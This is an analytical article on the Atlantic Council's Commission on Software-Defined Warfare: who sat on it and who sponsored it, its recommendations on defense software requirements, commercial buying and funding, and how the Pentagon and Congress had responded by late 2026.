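# The Atlantic Council's Commission on Software-Defined Warfare

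## Who sat on the commission, who paid for it and what it meant by software-defined warfare

The Commission on Software-Defined Warfare was a panel of former officials, retired officers, investors and technology executives that advised the US Defense Department on buying and using software, including artificial intelligence (AI). (The department has also been called the Department of War since September 2025.) The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, announced the panel in December 2023 and published its final report, with nine recommendations, in March 2025. The commission had no official powers, so only the department and Congress could carry out its advice.

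### How the Pentagon gets software

New software normally passes through four steps before troops can use it. Officials first write a requirement, the approved statement of what the system must do. They then ask Congress for money, which comes in separate accounts for research, procurement and operations, each with its own permitted uses. Next they sign a contract for either an existing commercial product or custom development. Finally, testers check that the software works and is secure.

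This order makes sense for a ship or a tank, whose design must be settled before a factory can build it. The commission's final report, *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), describes what happens when the department applies it to software. Officials often spend years on a requirement and then freeze it, whereas commercial developers start with a guess about what users need, show them an early version and change the plan after hearing back. The financial rules assume that a product moves from development to production to upkeep. Software engineers do all three at once for as long as the program is in use, and managers can lose months or years arguing over which account should pay for an update. A manager who requested the wrong mix of funding years earlier must get Congress to move the money or settle for a worse plan.

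Contracting and testing also cause delays. Federal law already favors commercial products, but the authors think the department's culture favors building its own, which costs more and takes longer. Testers default to decades-old live ranges that do not suit digital technology. They have also done most of their checking before a system enters service, although software keeps changing afterward. Tyler Sweatt, a commissioner who runs the software company Second Front Systems, said in Axios' *Future of Defense* (2025) that the Pentagon "buys metal well" but that nobody can buy software that way.

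The commission's diagnosis was not new in 2025. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, had published a long study of military software in 2019. Its opening chapter, *Who Cares*, called the Pentagon's methods "increasingly antiquated". McNamara and her co-authors take from that study the point that software is never finished, and on funding they follow a reform commission set up by Congress, which reported in March 2024. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies study requested by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, traced such studies back at least thirty years and pointed to a table of 37 of them. Another diagnosis is worth little after so many, but the Atlantic Council's commission said it aimed to go further and describe the outcomes it wanted. The fair test of its work is therefore whether its recommendations are specific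 enough for an official to carry out.

### From launch to final report

The Council's Forward Defense program, part of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, launched the commission on 8 December 2023. In its announcement, the Atlantic Council (2023) asked the members to propose changes to the laws, regulations and practices that stood in the way of a digital military. The chairs were Mark Esper, secretary of defense in 2019 and 2020; Christine Fox, acting deputy secretary in 2013 and 2014; and Mung Chiang, an electrical engineer who was president of Purdue University. Stephen Rodriguez, founder of the defense technology consultancy One Defense, directed the work. Whitney McNamara, Peter Modigliani and Tate Nurkin wrote the report.

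Besides the co-chairs, the final list has 14 commissioners, 21 "industry commissioners" and four advisers. The commissioners include two retired generals who served at the top of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (James Cartwright and Joseph Dunford), the Pentagon's former chief weapons buyer Ellen Lord, and investors such as Trae Stephens of Founders Fund and Paul Kwan of General Catalyst. The industry commissioners range from Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, to the founders of small AI and drone companies.

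Much of the team had just worked on the Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption, which the same program set up in 2022. That panel published its final report in January 2024, the month the new commission first met. Esper co-chaired both commissions, Rodriguez directed both, and McNamara and Modigliani helped write both reports. Cartwright and Lord were among the members who served on both. The earlier panel argued that the United States has plenty of innovation but that its military struggles to adopt it. In *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption*, McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues (2024) reported that six of the panel's ten recommendations had been fully or partly carried out by November 2023.

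That count is generous, because most of the actions they list are merely consistent with the commission's advice, and many were provisions in House or Senate bills that Congress had not yet reconciled. They report one explicit link, which is that the Navy's acquisition chief cited the commission when choosing an office to test managing related programs as a single portfolio.

The new commission first met on 17 January 2024, according to a notice from the Atlantic Council (2024). It worked mainly by interviewing people from the Pentagon, congressional staff, allied embassies, companies and other think tanks. The PDF of the report gives their number as "more than seventy", Axios reported "60-plus", and the web version, *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), gives "more than fifty". The report doesn't list the interviewees. The PDF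 is more reliable than the web version, which announces ten priority actions, possibly a leftover from the predecessor's ten, but lists nine. The web version also expands SGE, the abbreviation for special government employees, into "Search Generative Experiences", the name of a Google product.

Members began promoting the report before it was final. Lord and Sweatt wrote about it in Defense News in December 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Lord and Sweatt advocate for rapid adoption of cutting-edge defense software* (2024). The authors briefed reporters on 26 March 2025 and published the report the next day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered nearly all software programs onto a faster buying route earlier that month, so reform was already under way when the report came out.

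### What the term means

The phrase "software-defined warfare" predates the commission. In September 2022 another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published a paper titled "Software-Defined Warfare", which Defense One covered on its release in *DOD Must Put Software at the Core of Its Operations, Report Says* (2022). Nand Mulchandani, chief technology officer of the CIA, wrote the paper with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had been the first director of both Project Maven, which brought machine learning into military targeting, and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Fifteen months later Shanahan was a member of the Atlantic Council's commission.

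Shanahan and Mulchandani (2022), in *Software-defined warfare*, an article about their paper, explained that "software defined" comes from the computer industry, where it describes a way of designing systems. Engineers move the control functions of many separate machines into shared software, so that an operator can run all the machines as one platform. Applied to an army, this would mean central direction with decentralized execution. McNamara and her co-authors cite a later paper by Shanahan but not the 2022 one, so the two works are connected by a shared name and a shared member rather than by any acknowledged influence.

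The meaning of the term also shifted. In the launch announcement it covered regular updates and new software for existing systems and processes. McNamara and colleagues widened it to "the continuous integration and delivery of cutting-edge technology and leading interoperable software" into old and future systems, with the aim of a "software-centric, hardware-enabled" way of fighting. This means that the military keeps adding new software to its weapons, the software on different weapons works together, and hardware supports the software. The term is very broad and describes a way of equipping a force rather than any particular weapon or style of battle.

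The commission's report promises three benefits. The most urgent is getting more out of ships, aircraft and vehicles already in service by upgrading their software. The second is a future force of autonomous systems that engineers can keep improving. The third is ordinary administrative savings, which have little to do with warfare.

The commission argues that software is urgent because of China. It says American factories could not meet the demands of a major war, while China has both manufacturing strength and a deliberate push into AI and cloud computing. If war came this decade, US forces would fight it mostly with the equipment they have now. (Axios framed this as a hypothetical war with China in 2027.) New hardware would come too late, leaving software as the part of the force that could still change in time. This reasoning about timing is sound as far as it goes, but the report doesn't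 estimate how much of a shortage of missiles or ships better software could offset, and it cites no sources in its summary of China's progress.

Anthony Quitugua, a former Marine pilot who works in cybersecurity, placed the commission in a line of software-first thinking that runs from Project Maven through the 2022 paper. In *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force* (2025), Quitugua warned that forces built this way rely on networks that an enemy will jam, spoof or destroy. Satellites drop out, targeting data goes stale and login systems stop working without a connection. The warning applies more to the centralized design of 2022 than to the commission's first benefit, since a radar with better onboard software still works better when it is cut off. But it does apply to the commission's larger hope that units will share information faster than the enemy can.

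The nine recommendations fall under three headings:

- **Technology:** (1) department-wide data and shared tools for building AI; (2) software that works together across systems; (3) modern facilities for testing.
- **Process:** (4) commercial software as the default; (5) faster and more flexible requirements; (6) an end to restrictions on which account pays for software; (7) common measures of delivery and quality.
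- **People:** (8) software training across the workforce; (9) a software cadre, meaning a small group of experienced engineers who advise buyers and commanders but do not write the code themselves.

Each recommendation comes with a "success measure" and an invented example of how things would look if it worked, but no cost estimate. The predecessor was more specific, requesting $250 million in one case and setting deadlines of September 2024 in others.

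### The sponsors, and the objection to them

Twenty companies sponsored the commission. Booz Allen Hamilton, CAE, Helsing, Lockheed Martin and Second Front Systems were the five "foundational" sponsors. The other fifteen include established contractors such as Saab and Peraton and younger firms such as Scale AI, Skydio and Saronic. The report lists all the sponsors but not how much they paid.

Each of the twenty companies on the sponsor list had an executive among the 21 industry commissioners. The other industry commissioner was Adam Hammer of Roadrunner Venture Studios, which was not a sponsor. The seats seem to have belonged to companies more than to people, since new executives from Scale AI, CAE, Peraton and Kodiak Robotics replaced the original ones between the launch and the final report. That is in some tension with the report's statement that members took part in a personal capacity,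 though none of this proves that anyone bought a seat.

The Atlantic Council as a whole received $10.2 million from large Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, the most of any think tank studied, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at $2.53 million, again the highest among think tanks that disclose their donors. Both figures are conservative, because the researchers add up the low end of each donation range and count little beyond the hundred largest defense companies. They probably leave out money from start-ups like many of the commission's sponsors. Quincy is itself a think tank and opposes what it considers an overly militarized foreign policy.

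Its researchers worry that scholars may censor themselves to keep a donor, and that funding may limit which perspectives are heard. The second concern is more serious for this commission because the effect requires no pressure from anyone. A panel full of people who sell software to the military will sincerely believe that the military should buy more of it. Several recommendations would also help the sponsors directly. The commission wants officials to justify any decision not to buy commercial software, and suggests that the military's in-house software units might cut staff and buy more licenses. It would let some experienced vendors certify their own products, and it wants a review of conflict-of-interest rules so that engineers can move more easily between companies and the Pentagon.

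Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* recounts an Al Jazeera interview with the Council's Mark Massa, who also served on the commission's staff. The journalist Hind Hassan asked him how the Council could separate itself from the interests of weapons companies that fund it. Massa paused for ten seconds and then said only that many people had commented on the relationship. The exchange was about the Council in general, and an awkward answer on camera is weak evidence about any one report.

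The commission's defenders have three replies. The first is that the report names its sponsors, while roughly 40 percent of leading think tanks reveal no donors. Quincy's own researchers grant that pointing out a funding source does not impugn a scholar's independence. Still, readers have to compare two lists several pages apart to see how closely the sponsors and members overlap.

The second reply is that, according to a disclaimer in the report, the analysis belongs to the three authors alone and not to the commissioners or sponsors. The co-chairs weaken this reply in their foreword, where they present the recommendations as the commission's own work. The authors also had commercial ties. The report's biographies list Modigliani as an adviser to the defense software company Govini, McNamara as a vice president at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, and Nurkin as a partner at One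 Defense, which Rodriguez founded to move commercial technology into the defense industry. Rodriguez sat on the boards of fourteen venture-backed companies, and Fox served on governance and advisory boards that included Palantir's.

The third reply is the best one. Public bodies without these sponsors reached similar conclusions, some of them years earlier. The Defense Innovation Board called for an overhaul in 2019, and the National Academies committee also found that rigid processes hold programs back and that better software will need more flexible budgets and contracts. The agreement is not wholly independent, since McNamara once worked for the Board and the Academies' committee included people from commercial software vendors. The sponsors also don't all want the same thing. Rules that make it easy to swap one supplier's parts for another's would help a start-up and could take business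 from Lockheed Martin.

The agreement is weakest on buying commercial software by default. The Academies' committee thought that commercial vendors might do better than government programs in many ways. But it found that military systems face demands well beyond those on commercial products, because adversaries will try to break them and because a flaw can go unnoticed for years until combat exposes it. The commission therefore most needs outside evidence for this recommendation, which is also the one that would bring its sponsors the most business.

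## Setting requirements and choosing between commercial and custom software

The way officials write requirements often influences whether they choose commercial or custom software. If they specify hundreds of exact features, no commercial product is likely to have them all, and they end up paying for custom code. The commission recommended changes to both requirements (its fifth recommendation) and the choice between commercial and custom software (its fourth).

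### Replacing the fixed document

For 22 years, the Joint Staff reviewed requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). McNamara and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to exempt from JCIDS all software below the cost threshold for a major defense program. The exemption would cover new software and upgrades to old weapons, regardless of which buying rules a program followed.

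That last condition was the new part. In 2019 Congress had told the Pentagon to create the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for buying software in short, repeated releases, and had exempted programs on the pathway from JCIDS. The commission wanted to extend that exemption to software outside the pathway. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a team on the pathway must show that its software is fit for operations within a year of first committing money to development, then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Users must regularly judge whether the results are worth the cost.

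The military services would then set up their own process for software. A short document would record the initial need, and more detailed requirements would go into a backlog, a list of tasks that developers and users keep re-ranking as they learn what works. Hardware and software requirements would run on separate timelines, and engineers would test the two together once both were mature enough.

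The Army is trying something similar with the XM30, a new infantry combat vehicle. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), vendors are writing the vehicle's embedded software under rapid prototyping rules. A parallel effort on the software pathway is developing additional capabilities.

The commission gives the example of a weapon that cannot detect or react to enemy drones. Under the old process, its sponsor might have had to revise the approved requirement, get the revision through reviews by its own service and the Joint Staff, and only then change the contract. Under the new process, drone detection becomes the top priority for the next release, the vendors work on it with operators and testers, and better software reaches the weapon within weeks.

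This example somewhat overstates the proposal's benefits. The Pentagon already had a faster process for urgent needs from commanders in the field, so a drone threat in an active theater might never have gone through the ordinary reviews. Software also can't help if the weapon's sensors physically can't detect a small drone. The recommendation would probably matter more for routine improvements that commanders wouldn't call urgent but that add up over years.

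The success measure is that each service updates its requirements process to allow "greater speed, agility, and quality", with new training and guidance. It sets no target in days, so a service could meet it by publishing a policy. Experience on the pathway suggests that a policy alone would not be enough. In *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, O'Hearn, Smith and Creel (2026) drew on the Software Engineering Institute's work with Pentagon programs and found that some teams had pasted their old, detailed requirements into the pathway's shorter template. Others left out needs such as reliability and ease of maintenance, which engineers must know before they can design the system.

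### The end of JCIDS

The Pentagon soon went much further than an exemption. On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to close JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. On 7 November, a second memo with the same title, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), gave the Joint Staff another 120 days to withdraw the JCIDS manuals. The replacement for JCIDS took effect on 15 January 2026, four weeks after the deadline set in August.

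The commission had asked for relief for most software, but the closure also covered ships, aircraft and missiles. The November memo traces the change to an executive order of April 2025 and does not link the change to the commission. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, Congress had already told the department to modernize its requirements system.

In another respect, the order fell short of the recommendation because the November memo does not use the word "software" or mention backlogs or separate timelines for hardware. Feinberg left those details to the services, which had to review their own processes. He told them to allow for buying before building, and to let acquisition staff trade some performance for lower cost or faster delivery.

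Under the new Joint Force Requirements Process, the services approve their own requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' second-ranking officers and led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used to approve many of them but now ranks the most pressing problems the services share. A new board chooses among those problems and recommends money for them from a reserve that starts with the fiscal 2027 budget. A new engineering office takes the problems to companies and runs experiments. The Joint Staff keeps only the approvals that the law requires, and the November memo gave it 15 days for each. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing from the military health research symposium MHSRS, describes a shift from "consensus-based validation" to "productive adversarial debate".

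Under the change, a military service can normally approve the fix that its own weapon needs to detect drones. Whether the service does so any faster depends on its internal reviews.

One supporter quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) argued that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. That is some evidence against JCIDS, but programs may win exemptions because they are urgent or have powerful backers, and either could explain their success. In the same article, Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out that JCIDS took time but sought to make programs joint. The main objection to closing it is that services with more freedom may buy software that suits them but does not work with anyone else's, which is the opposite of what the commission wants. The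 new engineering office is supposed to fix such gaps, but it will concentrate on the problems near the top of the council's list.

By late 2026 the new process had mostly not been put into practice. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported its formal start in January. The Air Force (2026) then issued interim guidance to use until it finished its permanent policies. In October, Tran (2026) was still exploring in *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands* whether a regional or functional commander should take charge of a joint problem once it had funding.

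The best evidence so far comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, which compared each service's planned reforms with the way leading companies develop products. The services planned to give stakeholders a say in the decisions of portfolio managers, who oversee groups of related programs. But the plans fell short on iterative development and on letting those managers make trade-offs, partly because the services hesitated to give up control. The commission wanted similar practices for software. Because GAO assessed only plans, its findings can't show whether requirements now move faster, but they suggest that closing JCIDS was easier than getting the services to adopt these practices.

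### The case for buying commercial

The fourth recommendation would make commercial software the default. Early in a program, requirements, acquisition and contracting officials would check whether an existing product could do the job. They would compare the full time and cost of buying and building, including integration, testing and later updates. Officials who still wanted custom code would need a written justification and extra approval. They would also have to publish the decision when inviting bids, so that a vendor with a rival product could appeal.

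Much of this is already law. Section 3453 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the department to prefer commercial products where practicable and to research the market before writing new specifications. In 2016 Palantir sued under an earlier version of the statute and stopped the Army from awarding a contract for a custom intelligence system until it had properly considered commercial products. The commission would add a requirement that officials explain their reasoning early, when changing course costs less than a lawsuit. Congress has since used the fiscal 2026 authorization act to exempt "nontraditional" defense contractors from several accounting and pricing rules that deter commercial firms.

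McNamara and her co-authors explain how to apply the commercial default more fully than they justify it. They assert that custom software often costs more and takes longer, but they give no figures. Their only example is a hypothetical Army program that saves years and millions of dollars by dropping its plan for government-built autonomy software. They define success as a "significant increase" in the use of commercial software, with no baseline or target. They assume that this increase will improve cost, schedule and performance, so a department could meet the measure and still not know whether it had bought better software.

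Their cost argument may also be going out of date. In August 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Tools that write code make custom software cheaper, so the price gap between building and buying is likely to narrow, although someone still has to secure and maintain the result.

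### What Hegseth had already ordered

Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025) on 6 March 2025, three weeks before the commission published its report. In it he called software-defined warfare "the reality we find ourselves operating in today". The shared term does not prove influence, because people in Washington had used it since 2022.

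He made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all software development in business and weapon systems. For pathway programs still in planning, he also made Commercial Solutions Openings and Other Transactions the default ways of reaching a contract. In a Commercial Solutions Opening, officials publish a problem and companies propose commercial solutions. An Other Transaction is an agreement outside most normal procurement rules, often for a prototype.

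| Issue | Hegseth's order | The commission's request |
|---|---|---|
| Buying rules | Prefer the Software Acquisition Pathway | Amend the pathway's rules so that programs record their search for commercial products |
| Contracts | Use Commercial Solutions Openings and Other Transactions by default, where the law allows | Write contracts that leave room for commercial products and new vendors |
| Custom code | No extra justification | Written justification, extra approval and a published decision |
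| Source code | No instruction | Avoid "unrealistic demands" for it, but keep the ability to change course |
| Software factories | No instruction | Let technology chiefs share control of their funding |

Hegseth's order does not make commercial software the default, because the pathway's rules describe it as a way to acquire custom software and an Other Transaction can also pay for custom work. Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (August 2025) extended the pathway's scope for business systems to include configuring existing products and building new workflows on them. The Commercial Solutions Opening comes closest to what the commission wanted.

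Officials had some evidence for that method. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology firms, had used it for more than 500 awards since 2016, with 88 percent of the contracts going to nontraditional vendors, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*. One software project for Replicator, the Pentagon's program to field large numbers of drones, went from problem statement to award in 110 days. These figures show that the method is fast and attracts new companies, but they don't measure how much of the software reached troops or worked when it did. Other Transactions above $100 million still need a written determination, and those above $500 million require notice to Congress, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development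 Procurements*.

Use of the pathway has grown slowly. It had 57 programs in August 2023 and, by the commission's count, nearly 75 in early 2025. DevX, a technology news site, put the figure at 82 when Hegseth signed his memo. Few of the biggest weapon programs use it. In July 2026, GAO reported that its review of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs had found three on the pathway, up from none a year earlier. Two of the three switched after their five-year limits under prototyping rules expired.

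Uptake has been slow partly because a program that switches may have to rewrite its documents and renegotiate its contract. Officials told AFCEA's *DOD Strives To Revolutionize Software Acquisition* that they had found it hard to persuade older programs to switch. Another 48 programs in GAO's review used modern development methods under other buying rules. GAO warned that the requirements processes for such programs generally do not accommodate those methods, which supports the commission's view that requirements reform should cover all software, including software outside the pathway.

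### Software factories

Software factories are military units that write, test and release software in-house. The commission reported "growing concerns" that many had become bloated, with hundreds of people maintaining outdated and overly specialized services, though it named no factory and cited no audit. It wanted the military services' chief technology and information officers to share control of factory funding with the executives who run acquisition programs. They might then cut staff and buy more software licenses.

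GAO reports that the Pentagon's software modernization plan of April 2025 aims to make the "software factory ecosystem" the default for those who run military missions. GAO uses "software factory" to mean a shared set of development tools, and the commission also favors shared tools over separate ones. But the department and the commission disagree on how many service members and civilian government employees should write code.

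The commission hardly discusses the risk of cutting those people. A department that stops writing software gradually loses the ability to judge a vendor's work or take it over. The proposed software cadre would only partly make up for this, since its members would advise rather than write code.

### When the vendor sets the terms

Lock-in and price are familiar objections to commercial software. Once a military unit has trained its people and stored its data in one company's product, switching is expensive, and the company can raise its prices at renewal. The commission partly addresses this with standard interfaces, which let officials replace one product without rebuilding everything around it. It also wants contracts that let the department "update or pivot" if cost or performance proves unsuitable. But its list of costs to compare before buying doesn't include the cost of switching to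 another product later.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was over restrictions on use rather than cost or performance. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk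 Designation Upheld*, 2026).

The commission's clause on changing course covers cost and performance, so it would not have settled this dispute over permitted uses. Source code would not have helped much either, because an AI model's behavior depends mainly on its trained parameters, and having a copy of those would not by itself remove the limits in a license. Standard interfaces would have been more useful because they make it easier to switch to another company's model, although that company might set its own limits.

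The appeals court's reasoning raises a wider problem for the commercial default. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, but the commission counts continuous vendor updates as one of the main advantages of commercial software. A vendor that can update a product after delivery can usually also change it in ways the customer dislikes.

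Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is harder to remedy. Reuters reported in July 2025 that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022, an account that SpaceX called inaccurate. Also in July 2025, a fault in the company's internal software took the whole network down for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units lost their connections along the front. Starlink's source code would have been useless to Ukraine without the satellites, and a right to switch vendors helps little when no other network can do the same job. A contract that guaranteed service might have deterred a deliberate cutoff, but only a second way to communicate would have protected Ukrainian units from the outage.

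## Paying for software and measuring whether it is delivered

Once officials have chosen a product, they must pay for it from the right appropriation account. The commission's sixth recommendation would free program managers from sorting software work by account. The seventh would have them measure how quickly software reaches users and how well it works.

### One application, three accounts

The Pentagon's Financial Management Regulation separates expenses, which keep an organization running, from investments, which give it something lasting. Operations money is for expenses, while research and procurement money can cover both. Suppose a Marine Corps office wants a commercial application that plans routes for supply convoys. The rules that McNamara and colleagues quote would sort its costs roughly like this:

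| What the office pays for | How the rules class it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| A license with an annual fee | Expense | Operations or research |
| Changes so that the product works with military maps and radios | Commercial product that needs engineering and testing | Research |
| A complete system, bought and installed for $600,000 | Investment above a dollar threshold | Procurement |
| A minor update that fixes bugs | Maintenance | Operations |
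| A major upgrade that steers convoys around enemy drones | Significant improvement | Research |

The commission's report puts the threshold at $250,000. Congress raised it to $350,000 in the fiscal 2023 appropriations act, but the hypothetical purchase is well above both figures.

A 2021 Pentagon report to Congress, quoted in *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)* (Bianco and Hujber, 2024), described a different practice, in which programs had to buy any new license for three years with procurement money and then renew it with operations money. Two financial managers could therefore reasonably charge the same license invoice to different accounts.

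The program is more likely to stall over the upgrade. Suppose the office asked for mostly operations money two years ago because it expected only upkeep. Drivers now want the drone feature. The office can pay engineers to fix the routing code but not to add the feature, even if the same engineers could do both in the same week. The manager can wait for the next budget or ask Congress to move the money. Calling the feature "maintenance" would be quicker, but it risks violating the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending more than Congress has provided.

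This problem is worse for commands in the field because they have only operations money to upgrade their software. The Army tried to avoid the sorting by paying for software with research money alone. McNamara and her co-authors object that software then has to compete with hardware for a limited research budget.

### The proposed remedy

The commission would let a program spend any research, procurement or operations money appropriated for a software capability on any work the capability needs, whether new development or upkeep. This would apply whether the program built the software, bought it or subscribed to it. The Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, would write this into the regulation and issue a memo so that programs could start before the revision was ready.

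The recommendation's title, "Remove all restrictions on software funding", overstates the change, because Congress would still decide how much each capability received. The recommendation would count as a success if the comptroller issued a directive and explained it clearly to the workforce, but neither step would show whether software arrived sooner.

The idea resembles recommendation 11A of the congressional budget reform commission's March 2024 report, which would let any of the three kinds of money pay for the full cycle of software work. That commission preferred this to a special software account, which would create a new division between a program's software and hardware. Under such an account, a radar team would no longer argue over whether work is development or upkeep, but it might argue over whether a signal processor counts as software. The budget commission also stressed that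 programs would still have to justify their spending and follow existing law.

The Pentagon was already testing something close to a special account. Under the BA-8 pilots, chosen programs receive a single line of research money to cover development, purchase and upkeep. The Atlantic Council's commission wanted to end the pilots immediately and give every program the same freedom. It complained of problems with how the pilots were chosen and of unrealistic expectations about their results.

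### What the pilots found

Bianco and Hujber wrote their study as a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, which reissued it in March 2026. They read four reports that the Pentagon sent to Congress between October 2021 and February 2023 about the eight programs that joined the pilots in fiscal 2021, and they collected no new data.

Most of the programs reported large gains. In its first pilot year, an Air Force program for command and control in space delivered eight applications that operators accepted, up from three the year before. The office running a joint command and control system put its productivity gain at 125 percent. The agency building a new system for background investigations counted five times as many releases. The Army credited the single account with avoiding $1.1 million in costs on a cyber defense program.

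But the thesis concludes that the evidence can't show that BA-8 caused these improvements, because most of the programs had joined other reforms at the same time. The Air Force conceded that this was true of its space program, although it was confident that the single account had helped it spend money more efficiently. Another program, which tracks Pentagon acquisition data, did much better in fiscal 2021, yet its managers said BA-8 had not fundamentally changed how it could operate. Bianco and Hujber are not entirely consistent, because they also write that they can "confidently" credit the single account with major improvements in areas such as licensing and budget planning. The evidence for those improvements was mostly the programs' own ratings.

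The results are even harder to interpret because the Pentagon looked for pilot programs that already released software several times a year and had used modern methods for a few years. Such programs would probably have improved anyway. The comparison was also weak. It covered eight programs with traditional funding, and several agencies either made no comparison or couldn't draw a conclusion from it. One of the Army's comparison programs ran entirely on research money and reported no trouble with budget accounts, so some programs can get much of the benefit without a pilot.

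*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of the Use of Colorless Appropriations*, an earlier paper from the same school by Shimizu, Shifflett and Reed, has a similar limitation. It found better results at lower cost, but based this finding on how often programs aimed to release software rather than on a direct comparison of what they had achieved.

By February 2023, Senate appropriators would not support more pilots until the Pentagon produced better numbers, and the Navy said it needed more programs to produce them. Bianco and Hujber suggest adding programs for which the single account would be the only change. That is sensible, but it would be better to pick a pool of suitable programs and choose at random which switch first. Ending the pilots, as the commission advised, would have given up this chance to learn, but it might have been worth it if Congress had been willing to change the rules for everyone.

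### Congress declines

In July 2025 the Pentagon asked for almost exactly what the two commissions wanted. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals* (2025) included a draft clause for the appropriations act that would let operations, procurement and research money each pay for software throughout its life. Officials quoted recommendation 11A in support and did not mention the Atlantic Council's commission. Their wording was also looser than the commission's, because it covered "software and digital technology programs" in general and did not state that the money must have been appropriated for the same capability.

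House and Senate appropriators replied in the joint statement explaining the fiscal 2026 act, which the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) dates to 3 February 2026. They wrote in the statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, that they had seen "no new or compelling justification or quantitative analysis" for changing the structure of appropriations, including merging accounts into a "single color of money" ("color" is Washington slang for the type of account). They also strongly discouraged the Pentagon from requesting such changes in its fiscal 2027 budget. The passage covers budget flexibility in general and leaves little room for the software clause, though it does not discuss it.

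The Pentagon continued to expand its use of the BA-8 pilot account after the commission advised it to end the pilots. For fiscal 2026, it requested $402.8 million under BA-8 for its shared data platforms, according to HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*. This was a new budget line that combined earlier efforts.

Other members of Congress are more sympathetic. In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee included the reform in its part of the defense authorization bill, the yearly bill that sets military policy. Section 1511 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon rewrite its financial regulation so that any of its main appropriations could pay for software throughout the software's life. This is closer to the commission's request than the Pentagon's own clause was, because it would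 change the regulation. The Pentagon seems to have heeded the appropriators, since its budget reform page, the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, lists proposals for fiscal 2026 but none for fiscal 2027.

The fiscal 2027 appropriations are late. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). On 23 November, nearly two months into the fiscal year, Congress still had to settle the final figures (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

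### Why Congress wants separate accounts

Separate accounts let Congress pay for the upkeep of a system without paying to expand it. If the accounts merged, a manager could use upkeep money to start a feature that Congress had declined to fund, then ask for more upkeep money the next year. The accounts also expire at different times, usually after one year for operations, two for research and three for procurement. If officials could pay for software from any account, they might spend leftover operations money on it in September because that money was about to expire.

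The appropriators also wrote that moving money during the year without enough oversight creates uncertainty for programs and suppliers. They blamed the Pentagon for much of the delay, because their staff spend so much time waiting for officials to explain requests to move money. They noted that the Pentagon had not provided complete budget details for $23 billion in funding for Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system. Legislators are unlikely to give up one of their controls when they can't get those details.

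They approved all 13 of the Army's requests to combine budget lines within an account, but refused to raise the $15 million limit above which the Pentagon must consult Congress before moving money. The limit is lower for a small procurement or research line, at 20 percent of the line, so the Pentagon can move only $2 million into or out of a $10 million program without approval.

Reformers answer that the division between accounts doesn't fit software work. The Pentagon argued in its 2025 proposal that, unlike with hardware, programs can't easily separate fixing code from adding to it. If so, the accounts show Congress less than they appear to, because two programs can do the same work and label it differently. A program can also have enough money in total and still leave a security flaw unfixed because the money is in the wrong account.

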